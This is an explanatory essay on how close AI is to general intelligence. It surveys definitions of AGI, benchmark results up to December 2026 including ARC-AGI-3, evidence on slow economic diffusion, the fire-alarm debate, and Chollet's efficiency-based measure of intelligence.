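It does show that models and people find different things hard. In the wider set of original questions, people were most accurate on vision and least accurate on mathematical and rule-following tasks, while the order was reversed for models. A manager who judges an AI system like a job applicant could easily be misled, because a system that is excellent at mathematics may still be unable to count.

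*HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses in AI models, using 2,876 visual questions that people find easy. In July 2026, *An Exam for Active Observers* reported a much larger gap between models and people on 85 problems that require repeatedly scanning an image or following a path through it. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6% of them, while three people averaged 96.1%.

Newer models may do much better at vision tasks. On the vision questions in Humanity's First Exam, Claude Fable 5.2 had a consistency score of 62%, twice the score of its predecessor, Fable 5.1. Poor vision therefore looks more like a weakness that developers are reducing than a permanent limit, though nobody knows how far it will improve.

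### The AGI score and learning on the job

Hendrycks and colleagues tried to combine such strengths and weaknesses into one number. Their paper, *A Definition of AGI*, uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from decades of human ability tests. It scores AI systems on ten abilities:

- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- on-the-spot reasoning
- working memory, for holding information during a task
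- long-term memory storage, for retaining new information
- long-term memory retrieval, for recalling it accurately
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

Each ability contributes up to ten points, so an AI that matches a well-educated adult in all of them scores 100%. In the original paper, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, but these results are now old. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) used the paper's figures to analyze AI abilities as late as November 2026. The improvements in vision suggest that the best current models would score higher than GPT-5, but a reliable estimate would require rerunning all the tests.

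Adding up the ten scores can hide a serious gap. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that can't retain anything between sessions is generally intelligent, however high its other scores are. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) similarly objects that an average lets strength in one ability make up for the absence of another. For example, a system with 90% in nine abilities and zero in memory storage would average 81%. Its geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, would be zero.

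The choice of average affects how close a system appears to be to AGI, but not whether it meets the definition, because a score of 100% requires full marks in every ability. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) concludes that the systems tested in 2025 fail the definition because they do not match an educated adult across the whole range of abilities.

The clearest failure is in storing new memories. Developers normally stop adjusting a model's internal numbers before they release it, so it learns nothing lasting from use. In 2025 Reynolds described many models as having no real ability to store new memories. The models compensated by taking in very long texts at once or by looking up saved documents. This lets an AI assistant read notes about a client's preferences before each job. But a human assistant who has worked for that client for a year also gets better at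 the job in ways that nobody has written down.

Good notes might be an adequate substitute for memory in many jobs. LEAP's definition of AGI depends only on the quality of the work, so it doesn't matter whether a system remembers a client or rereads a file. Hendrycks and colleagues' definition is stricter because they test memory as an ability in itself.

Most of this evidence leaves out physical work. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* points out that Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory abilities from the list of human abilities they started with. METR's tasks are mainly about software and research, and Humanity's Last Exam has no physical tasks. A system could get a perfect score on all three and still be unable to load a dishwasher. The mistakes about positions and partly hidden objects are only weak evidence that robots would struggle, because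 a robot can also use touch and depth sensors.

### Which definitions current systems meet

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued in 2023 that AGI requires only breadth. By that standard, it already exists. A single model can prove theorems, write software and explain a tax rule, and earlier complaints about models' mathematical ability are out of date.

Competent AGI on Morris and colleagues' scale is probably close, because the best models at least match the median skilled adult in mathematics, in coding and on most simple questions. The main doubt is whether models can learn new skills, which the scale also counts. A second doubt is that the scale covers all non-physical tasks, but researchers have mostly tested models on tasks with answers that are easy to check.

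AI systems are still some way short of LEAP's definition, which sets a 90th-percentile standard. The Scale AI result suggests that in June agents often failed to meet even an ordinary professional standard, and METR's staff didn't find the AI-designed tests useful. Models also can't meet Hendrycks and colleagues' definition until they can store new memories.

HLMI and FAOL are further away. People still do many tasks better than machines, from following a line through a tangled picture to judging a philosophical argument. Proofs and software tests provide hardly any evidence about physical jobs, so someone can expect office work to be automated soon and plumbing to take decades without contradiction.

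## Why can progress toward general intelligence be hard to see?

Few people read machine-checked proofs or follow METR's time horizons. Most judge AI by whether it can take over a whole piece of work, and by that standard a system can improve for years while appearing to make almost no progress.

### Small errors in long tasks

An improvement that is hard to notice on a single step can make a large difference on a long task. Suppose a task has 50 steps and a single mistake ruins the result. A system that gets each step right 98% of the time will finish the task only 36% of the time (0.98^50 ≈ 0.36), while one that gets each step right 99.8% of the time will finish it 90% of the time.

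The table shows what happens when the error rate keeps halving.

| Errors per step | Chance of finishing all 50 steps |
|---|---|
| 16% | 0.02% |
| 8% | 1.5% |
| 4% | 13% |
| 2% | 36% |
| 1% | 61% |
| 0.5% | 78% |
| 0.25% | 88% |

The first halving of the error rate adds less than two percentage points to the chance of completing the task, while the halving from 4% to 2% adds 23. Someone who checks only whether the task gets done would see a long run of failures and then an apparent breakthrough, even if the error rate fell at the same pace throughout.

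Real errors don't multiply this simply. If the answers in Humanity's First Exam were independent, the five best models would get 16 in a row right only 61% of the time. They actually averaged 86% because their mistakes clustered on particular questions. Systems can also catch their own mistakes, and one that fixes half of them before they do any damage effectively moves down a row in the table.

A system can fail a long task whether it is still improving or has stopped, so failure doesn't show that success is close. Researchers can distinguish the two cases only by measuring performance on shorter tasks.

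Something similar happens with jobs. If AI takes over half of an accountant's hours, the accountant can serve twice as many clients. At 90% the accountant can serve ten times as many, and at 95% twenty times, so the last few percentage points matter far more than the first. As long as a few tasks remain, clients still need an accountant, and people can truthfully say that AI can't do the job. But if AI did 95% of most office jobs, companies would need far fewer office workers unless demand for their work grew enormously. Employment could therefore hold steady while AI does some of people's work, but probably not if it does nearly all of it.

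Tests that are easy to grade can also hide gaps, since a system that passes the bar exam may still be unable to practice law. Second Thoughts' *AI is Racing Forward*, written before the full release of OpenAI's reasoning model o1, uses the analogy of a robot that wins Olympic gold in skiing, gymnastics and swimming. The robot looks ready to win everything until people notice that it has never tried a sport with an opponent or a teammate. One reader replied that some of the essay's examples of missing abilities, such as fixing an underperforming team, mainly require access to the team's messages. If so, some gaps could close quickly once companies grant that access.

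### Slow diffusion

A system that can do a job changes little until people use it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor build their argument on this point. They distinguish inventing new methods, such as language models, from developing products, deciding to adopt them and spreading their use through the economy. Each stage has its own speed limit, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect transformative economic effects to take decades. They count major technologies such as electricity and the internet as "normal" too.

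Slow adoption can also hold back the technology itself. In slides on the paper, Narayanan argues that AI has finished learning from the internet and now has to learn by doing, which requires people to use it. Self-driving cars took decades partly because so many unusual situations arise on the road, according to an article on the argument in the magazine Prospect. Hospital systems for predicting conditions such as sepsis have often failed in real use.

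The slides also show why national statistics could miss a useful technology. Fairly early in its adoption, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but only for 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Narayanan puts the gain in labor productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that people got about a quarter more done in those hours. Even if AI had doubled output in those hours, the gain across the economy would have been at most 3.5%.

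*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) sorts opinions by whether people take AI's potential seriously and whether they take the obstacles to its use seriously. Many heads of AI companies take only the potential seriously, and so do some of the industry's strongest critics. Others treat existing professions and rules as fixed and want AI to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues want people to take both seriously. For example, clinical trials will still take years even if AI speeds up drug discovery, so they think people should ask how to make trials faster. The essay announces their new research organisation, which gives them some interest in presenting their position as neglected.

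The 2025 paper forecasts that AI's capabilities will keep improving quickly, so its argument about slow diffusion isn't a denial of progress. But that argument can't show how close AGI is, because it implies small economic effects for now whether AGI is two or thirty years away. The paper also sets out a worldview without defending it against every objection, and it gives no probabilities.

### The American economy in late 2026

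US economic figures show no general upheaval. In November 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, that output per hour was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, a growth rate at the low end of its range over the past two years. Unemployment was 4.0% in November, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*, although hiring had stalled.

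Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, from December 2026, reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month in a labor force of more than 160 million. The count leaves out jobs that companies decided not to fill, and some companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Goldman thinks AI is hurting employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry. But it estimates that construction employment tied to data centers is 319,000 jobs above trend, so a stable national total can hide large changes in particular occupations.

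Software companies should feel the effects of AI earlier than most, because it is good at programming and programmers have adopted it quickly. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026 using records of code, assigned tasks and meetings. They compared firms that adopted AI tools early with firms that adopted them later or not at all. Coding agents, which carry out long programming tasks with little supervision, led firms to write 30% more lines of code. Finished work didn't increase by a statistically significant amount, and the estimates rule out a gain of more than 12%. Chen and Stratton found no sign that firms had taken on bigger tasks, which would have hidden a gain.

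The extra code was delayed in review, where other programmers check it before release. *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, on the French site Developpez, reports that reviews took 49% longer and requests for revision nearly doubled. A shortage of reviewers is the sort of bottleneck Narayanan and Kapoor describe, and a firm could reduce it by reorganising. But a larger share of the code also needed changes, which suggests that some of it was worse, a limit of the AI itself.

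News of the study spread in October under headlines such as Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026). That headline goes further than the evidence, because the study can't rule out a 10% gain in finished software, which would be large in most industries. The data also end in March 2026, before the release of several stronger models. Chen and Stratton found no significant effect on jobs and could rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in the firms' total staff.

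### Unreleased models

People outside AI companies see the technology late. The model that disproved Erdős's conjecture was internal to OpenAI, so the public learned of its abilities only because the company announced the result. If a company keeps a model to itself for six months while time horizons double every 3.6 months, its horizon will be about three times as long as that of the best public model.

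Even evaluators with access to a company's internal data can't always publish what they see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* drew on Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers speed up. METR also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

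Sarma and colleagues consider AI's contribution to AI research the most relevant early sign of rapid gains. They think that only the leading laboratories can track it well and that outsiders' estimates from indirect signs will be far less reliable. But a laboratory that shares this information may help its competitors or attract regulators. Outsiders' access has improved somewhat. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions.

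Secrecy can explain why the public is some months behind the laboratories, but it doesn't explain a gap of many years well, because companies that compete for customers and investors have good reasons to release or at least announce their best work. The fact that laboratories could be hiding progress isn't evidence that they are, because outsiders would be just as uncertain if there were nothing to hide.

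### The AI effect

Progress can also be hard to see because standards change. Researchers have long complained about the "AI effect", by which people stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Yudkowsky (2017) argues in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that this reaction, which many enthusiasts consider unfair, is partly justified. Nobody knows in advance how much intelligence a task requires, so the first impressive tasks that machines master will tend to be those whose difficulty people most overestimated. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, people learned something about progress in AI, but also that a machine can play chess without much general intelligence.

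Conversation may be a more recent case. In the same essay, Yudkowsky treated an AI that seems smart in conversation as already an AGI. After ChatGPT appeared, a reader commented that it seemed smart in conversation and asked whether that made it an AGI. Few people would now call an AI an AGI just because it converses well. They may have learned that conversation is a poor test, or raised the standard because a machine met it.

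To show that they aren't just moving the target, critics who reject a test of general intelligence should have a reason that doesn't depend on a machine having passed it. Critics could reject chess because Deep Blue could do nothing else. That objection doesn't work for a language model that passes a mathematics test and can also write software and explain a contract. Written definitions also make it harder for either side to move the target. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), for example, has kept its wording for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) almost unchanged since 2016.

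### The fire alarm debate

Yudkowsky's main argument is that people will never get a clear, generally accepted sign that AGI is near. He starts from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling out questionnaires. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored it did so only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky concludes that people hold back for fear of looking foolish, and that a fire alarm works mainly by letting everyone know it is now acceptable to leave. He argues that nothing will do this for AI, because experts will be able to dispute every sign short of AGI itself.

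The essay's historical cases are about people who misjudged their own work. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium couldn't sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. If Wright and Fermi couldn't foresee these advances, people who knew less had little chance, because the date of an invention depends on those who know the most. Researchers also tend to judge how far away an advance is by how hard the work feels with today's tools, though better tools may soon make it easy.

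Yudkowsky describes a conference panel at which prominent researchers agreed that AGI was far off. He asked them for the least impressive thing they were confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered tentatively. One named a robot that could put away dishes without breaking any. The other said that no program would reach 80% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which a reader needs common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. An unexpected breakthrough on these came a few months later. It fell short of 80%, but Yudkowsky suspected that the researcher now felt less sure of the prediction.

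A reader's comment on the essay suggests another reason why the arrival of AGI could look sudden. Suppose AGI requires three abilities and AI acquires them one at a time. It won't count as AGI until it has the third, but it will keep improving at the first two in the meantime. By the time the third reaches human level, the other two may be far above human level. Storing new memories could be one such missing ability today.

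Wright and Fermi are hand-picked examples, however. Simon and Minsky were also leaders in their field, and they expected human-level AI far too early. Together, these cases show that researchers are unreliable judges of how far away a breakthrough is, but they give no reason to think that AGI is close whenever researchers say it is far away.

In *Beyond fire alarms* (2021), Katja Grace agrees with about half of Yudkowsky's essay but disputes its account of alarms. She points to a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which a person surrounded by calm actors did not leave, even though a real alarm was also ringing. People often ignore alarms, and when they do leave, it may be because someone in authority tells them to or because the noise is unbearable.

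According to Grace, people usually respond to danger as evidence and discussion gradually build up, with a few people risking embarrassment early. Scientists were already investigating damage to the ozone layer when a 1976 report from the US National Academy of Sciences supported their concern and countries began to ban the chemicals responsible. Worries about recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, also began with a few people and led to the Asilomar conference on its risks, although some scientists objected until the end. Grace accepts that fear of embarrassment slows this process but sees no sign that it stops it.

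Some of Grace's evidence is thin, including two videos, a collection of social media posts and short histories. But events since 2021 fit the gradual account fairly well. After ChatGPT, ESPAI's respondents moved their forecast for high-level machine intelligence 13 years earlier, and by 2026 employees of the leading companies were signing public warnings. Yudkowsky was right that no single event would settle the matter, since experts' forecasts still range from 2027 to the next century.

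Grace also observes that people build fire alarms and agree in advance what to do when they ring. Governments could do something similar for AI. Sarma and colleagues propose two triggers that should make planners reconsider late dates for AGI. One is an AI system that can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, and the other is AI automating more than half of AI research.

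### What would count against AGI being near?

Even if AGI could arrive without warning, a lack of warning may still be evidence that it isn't close. But a forecast that keeps giving the same waiting time isn't necessarily mistaken. A reader defended Yudkowsky with the example of a 20-sided die. Someone who rolls it until a 1 comes up should always expect to need 20 more rolls, even just before the 1 appears.

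But this assumes that the player knows how many sides the die has. Suppose it is equally likely to have 20 or 200 sides. After 20 rolls without a 1, the chance that it has 20 sides falls from 50% to 28%. Each year without AGI should likewise make forecasters somewhat less confident that AGI is likely in any given year. Another reader of the essay similarly objected that absence of evidence still counts, if only weakly.

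The more likely a sign would be to appear if AGI were near, the more its absence suggests that AGI is not near. Low unemployment is weak evidence, because slow adoption could delay job losses for years. Calm markets should be stronger evidence, because investors try to anticipate change. 80,000 Hours (2025) listed calm markets and governments' lack of urgency among the reasons to expect AGI later, though it still thought AGI could arrive very soon. The argument about markets has weakened since then. Anthropic reached a value of roughly $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading in November 2026, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. Still, investors can expect large profits from AI without expecting AGI.

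Open-ended research would be a stronger test. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with and without checkable answers. When they had leading AI agents attempt original AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the test regularly with newer models. If several more generations fail while scores on checkable tasks keep rising, that would be substantial evidence against AGI being near, and slow diffusion couldn't explain the failures. The same would be true if time horizons stopped growing for a year or two while companies kept spending more on training.

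People who expect AGI soon should also be able to answer a version of Yudkowsky's question to the panel by naming the least they are confident AI will do within two years. The AI Futures Project's forecasters have come close, saying they expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. If 2028 begins without one, they won't be able to blame slow diffusion, because their forecast is about what a company has in its own laboratory. However, outsiders may need the kind of access METR has to check whether the forecast came true.

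## Does success in narrow systems count as progress?

When a machine masters something difficult, people often call it a step toward general intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this the "first-step fallacy", a term from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early researcher in machine translation. The fallacy is to assume that AI research has been moving along a single line toward human-level intelligence since its first programs, so that any improvement counts as progress. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to thinking that a monkey is on its way to the moon because it has climbed a tree. Climbing does bring the monkey closer, but it can't get much further that way.

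In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) denies that narrow and general intelligence lie on one continuum. Systems trained on data often learn shortcuts, statistical patterns that produce correct answers for the wrong reasons. Skills that depend on shortcuts tend to fail when the situation changes, and they don't carry over to new tasks. Mitchell adds that researchers hide this problem when they name a benchmark after the ability they hope it measures. By 2021, machines had beaten people on the General Language Understanding Evaluation, but they were far from understanding language in general.

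Mitchell gave three examples of systems that people had called first steps: Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Deep Blue's methods were of little use outside chess, and IBM's attempts to use Watson in medicine largely failed, but GPT-3 led directly to ChatGPT. People had made the same claim about all three, so the claim alone did little to show which systems would lead to further progress, even though it described GPT-3 well.

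Real progress can still be a poor basis for a forecast. In 1958 the *New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected the perceptron, an early neural network, to walk, talk and be conscious. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed how little such a network could do. Yet Mitchell describes the perceptron as a precursor of today's deep neural networks.

Three questions help determine whether a narrow success is a step toward AGI: does the method work on other tasks, can one system do both the old task and the new one, and does learning one task make the next easier to learn? If only the method carries over, researchers have learned something general, but the system hasn't. The third test is the most demanding, and people usually pass it. For example, someone who speaks Spanish will learn Italian faster than someone who doesn't.

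### From Go to language models

AlphaGo, the DeepMind system that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined neural networks with a search. One network suggested promising moves and another estimated who was winning, so the search could concentrate on the most likely continuations. AlphaGo learned first from human games and then by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaZero, learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi without human games, given only the rules. MuZero wasn't given even the rules. It learned to predict what mattered about the results of its moves, and it mastered dozens of Atari video games as well as the three board games.

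In November 2019, Chollet wrote in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that AlphaGo and AlphaZero had not yet found any use outside board games. Two weeks later, DeepMind published MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero. The company has since used descendants of these systems to find faster ways of multiplying matrices and to compress online video, so the method does work on tasks other than board games.

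The trained systems carried over much less. AlphaZero used the same algorithm for each game but trained a separate network from scratch, so the network that had mastered chess couldn't play Go. Later researchers reduced the amount of play needed to learn each game. In 2021 EfficientZero, which builds on MuZero, reached a typical score slightly above a human tester's after two hours of play per Atari game. But this came from a better algorithm, and the system still started each game without any training from the others.

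Developers now train language models with reinforcement learning that is partly similar to AlphaZero's. AlphaZero's training strengthened the moves that led to wins, and a language model's strengthens the reasoning that solves a checkable problem. Second Thoughts pointed out in 2024 that the long chains of reasoning in OpenAI's o1 came from a new training approach and didn't simply appear as models got bigger.

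AlphaGo's search was harder to transfer to language models. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had difficulty using a similar search with its reasoning model R1. A text can continue in far more ways than a game of Go, and training a network to judge a half-finished argument is hard. DeepSeek got good results by rewarding correct final answers instead. Reinforcement learning is also decades older than AlphaGo, so AlphaGo deserves only part of the credit for its use in language models.

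### AlphaFold and the Mathematical Olympiad

AlphaFold has been more useful to science than any game-playing system, and two of its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. But its success did little to improve AI at other kinds of tasks. It learned from protein structures that biologists had spent decades determining, and DeepMind designed much of the network around the geometry of proteins and the similarities between related ones. A later version also predicts how proteins bind to DNA and small molecules, a closely related problem.

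AlphaFold benefited from general methods more than it contributed to them. Its network relies heavily on attention, a technique for working out which parts of the input are relevant to each other. Researchers had developed attention for translating languages, so AlphaFold's success is good evidence that the technique is widely useful, but weak evidence that machines are becoming more general. A general-purpose system can also run AlphaFold as a tool. This extends what the system can do, as a calculator does for a person, but doesn't improve its ability to learn.

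In mathematics, general-purpose models overtook specialised systems within a year. In July 2024 two DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal. AlphaProof used AlphaZero's algorithm to search for proofs in Lean. People first had to translate the problems into formal language. The systems took up to three days on a problem, while contestants have nine hours for all six.

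In July 2025 general-purpose models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six Olympiad problems, which is gold-medal standard. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the contestants' time limit. Google had given its model extra solutions and some general hints about Olympiad problems, so its success was partly due to special preparation. Still, models of this kind can also write software or summarise a contract, which AlphaProof could not. Successors to these general-purpose models produced the mathematical breakthroughs of 2026.

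A skeptic could fairly have called AlphaProof narrow in 2024, but general-purpose models overtook it in Olympiad mathematics a year later. How much AlphaProof contributed to those models is unclear, because the companies have published few details of how they trained them. A narrow system can show that a machine can do a task, even if general-purpose systems learn to do it in a different way.

### Chollet's measure of intelligence

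Chollet's 2019 paper explains why skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence. Developers can reach any level of skill by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying unlimited training data. Chollet's simplest example is a giant lookup table that stores situations from a video game along with a good action for each. In a new situation, it returns the action stored for the most similar one. With enough entries, the table could master any game that developers can play endlessly to collect data, but it would be useless for anything else.

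OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, had some of the same weaknesses. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top players. But it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, players below champion level found ways to beat it reliably.

People easily misjudge narrow systems because skill is better evidence of general ability in a person than in a program. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it with abilities that also work on other things. A chess program's skill may come from its engineers instead. Chollet argues that in that case the intelligence was theirs, and the program is no more intelligent than a sheet of paper with a proof written on it.

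Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Each task contributes roughly this much to a system's intelligence:

skill × difficulty of generalizing / (prior knowledge + experience)

The difficulty term rises as the test differs more from anything the system or its developers have seen. The denominator counts only information about the task. If two systems reach the same skill on the same task, but one needed 10 units of information and the other 1,000, the first gets 100 times as much credit. These quantities are very hard to measure, so Chollet recommends comparing only systems that start with similar prior knowledge.

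The November 2025 essay *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* applies this kind of reasoning to AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that plays StarCraft II. AlphaStar needed 60,000 years of play against itself to reach the top league. A professional who had played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have only about 23 years of practice, so people learn the game more than 2,500 times faster. The essay concludes that AGI has less than a one in 1,000 chance of arriving by the end of 2032.

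The comparison somewhat overstates how fast people learn, because they already know how to see, plan and read instructions when they start the game. A pretrained language model has also learned a lot before it starts a new task, so AlphaStar's slow learning doesn't show that such a model must learn slowly too. The essay's other main evidence was that no language model had produced a correct new idea in any field, and the mathematical results of 2026 have refuted that.

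*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) questions whether a notion as broad as intelligence can be reduced to efficiency at acquiring skills, as Chollet defines it, but accepts that this efficiency is one sign of intelligence. A slow learner who ends up with deep understanding would score badly on Chollet's measure, although most people would call that person intelligent.

### How an ARC task works

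To test this kind of intelligence, Chollet made 1,000 puzzles by hand and called them the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of colored grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In one puzzle, the rule is to complete a symmetrical pattern.

The test-taker then sees a new first grid and has to construct the second, choosing its height, width and the color of every cell. One wrong cell makes the answer wrong, but Chollet's original rules allow three attempts. Every puzzle has its own rule, and Chollet kept some puzzles secret so that developers couldn't prepare for them. The puzzles require no language or general knowledge, only basic notions such as objects, counting and symmetry. In *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Mitchell called ARC a promising way to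 test how well machines form abstractions.

ARC-AGI-2 has the same format but more complex puzzles. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, replaces them with simple games that come without instructions. At each step the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and a list of permitted actions. The player has to work out what the objects are, what the actions do and what counts as winning.

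ARC-AGI-3's scoring comes close to Chollet's definition. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people seeing the game for the first time. A system gets 100% if it completes every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), says that people can solve 100% of the games while leading AI systems score below 1%. That contrast is somewhat misleading because the human figure counts solved games, while the AI figure also reflects efficiency, so an AI that solves a game with many more actions than people need can still get a low score.

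### The scores up to December 2026

| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | Contest winner | About 20% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | OpenAI's o3 | 76–88%, depending on computing budget |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | Contest winner | 24% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2026 | Contest winner | 91% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Best leading model | 0.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 8% |
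| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 63%, or 99.9% with reasoning retained |
| ARC-AGI-3 | December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70%, or 100% with reasoning retained |

*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,455 teams entered the first contest on ARC-AGI-2. A year later, four teams scored above 85%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). Contest entries have to run without internet access on modest hardware, so their scores aren't directly comparable with those of the leading companies' models.

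The two figures for each Astra model come from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the game. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other harness also preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of one game when it could keep its reasoning and condense long histories. No leading model had got past the first level of that game with the standard harness. A human player also remembers earlier thoughts, so the higher figures are probably a better guide to what the models can do, though the standard harness is fairer for comparing companies.

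A harness can also supply some of the intelligence. In July Zeng and colleagues had existing models write each game's rules as a computer program, check the program against what happened in the game and use it to plan. This raised scores to about 99% without changing the models. But they used the public games, reran the lower-scoring games with a stronger model and kept the better result. By Chollet's reasoning, some of the credit belongs to the people who designed this method.

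By September, GPT-6 Astra was doing something similar without that harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how it turned unfamiliar games into logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track them. The model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. This is the best evidence so far that a general-purpose system can learn some new tasks as efficiently as people.

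These results don't rule out the possibility that the skill came from extensive training on similar tasks. The foundation can hide its test games, but it can't stop a company from building thousands of similar ones and training a model on them. The leading entrants in 2025 trained on hundreds of thousands of artificial puzzles. A good score also doesn't require a general-purpose system. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million adjustable numbers, tiny by current standards, scored 36% on ARC-AGI-2. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program with no neural network that scored 13% on ARC-AGI-2's public puzzles. Mitchell's warning about benchmark names therefore applies to "ARC-AGI" too.

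*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) provides evidence that one model can do both kinds of task. Frieder's entries used the same open language model for both and scored 87% on the public leaderboard for the puzzles and 76% on the one for the games. However, an engineer had to adapt the system around the model with a different procedure for each test, and Frieder credits the results to many separate design choices.

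Researchers have mostly not tested whether learning one game makes the next easier to learn. Frieder's system kept notes on what it learned about a game, without changing the model's weights. *PotARCin* (2026) tests a smaller version of this problem, whether a model that has worked out the rule of an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle can reuse it in closely related ones. A person who couldn't do that would seem to have found the answer without really learning the rule.

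### What Chollet concludes

Chollet has long argued that larger models alone won't produce general intelligence. The abstract of his talk in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (Chollet, 2025) says that large-scale pretraining had "plateaued on true generalization". According to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, he expects progress to come from systems that adapt to new problems and develop their own solutions, as programmers do. ARC Prize (2025) credited that year's gains to refinement loops, in which a system proposes a solution, checks it and revises it, but said that AGI still required new ideas.

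The 2026 results support the claim about adaptation, since the successful systems formed hypotheses about each game and tested them. They give less support to the idea that pretraining was a dead end, because the models that adapted well had all been pretrained.

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It uses its tests to measure how far AI is from that goal, so it doesn't treat a perfect score on one version as AGI. Its next test, ARC-AGI-4, is due in early 2027 and will focus on inventing new ideas. Chollet said in 2024 that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. That standard allows ARC Prize to replace a test without moving the target, but only if ordinary people find the new one easy, and many of them may struggle to invent genuinely new ideas.

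### Hanson's survey of subfields

In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson asked roughly a dozen AI researchers how far their own subfields had come toward human-level ability in the previous 20 years. They typically answered 5–10%, and most had noticed no acceleration. At those rates, getting from the start to human level would take 200 to 400 years, so Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably centuries away. Mitchell, one of the researchers Hanson asked, estimated 5% for analogy-making.

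Müller and Bostrom surveyed experts at about the same time and got a median date of 2040 for human-level machines. Hanson trusted the subfield answers more because researchers have seen the progress in their own area, while hardly anyone has experience judging the whole field. His argument is reasonable, but the sample was small and informal, and nobody has defined what 5% of the way to human-level analogy-making means. The calculation also assumes that progress will continue at the same pace.

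Deep learning took off in the same year, and the pace of progress changed. A similar projection from ESPAI's 2023 answers was 19 years. The gap between two decades and several centuries is too large to come from the slightly different wording of ESPAI's question.

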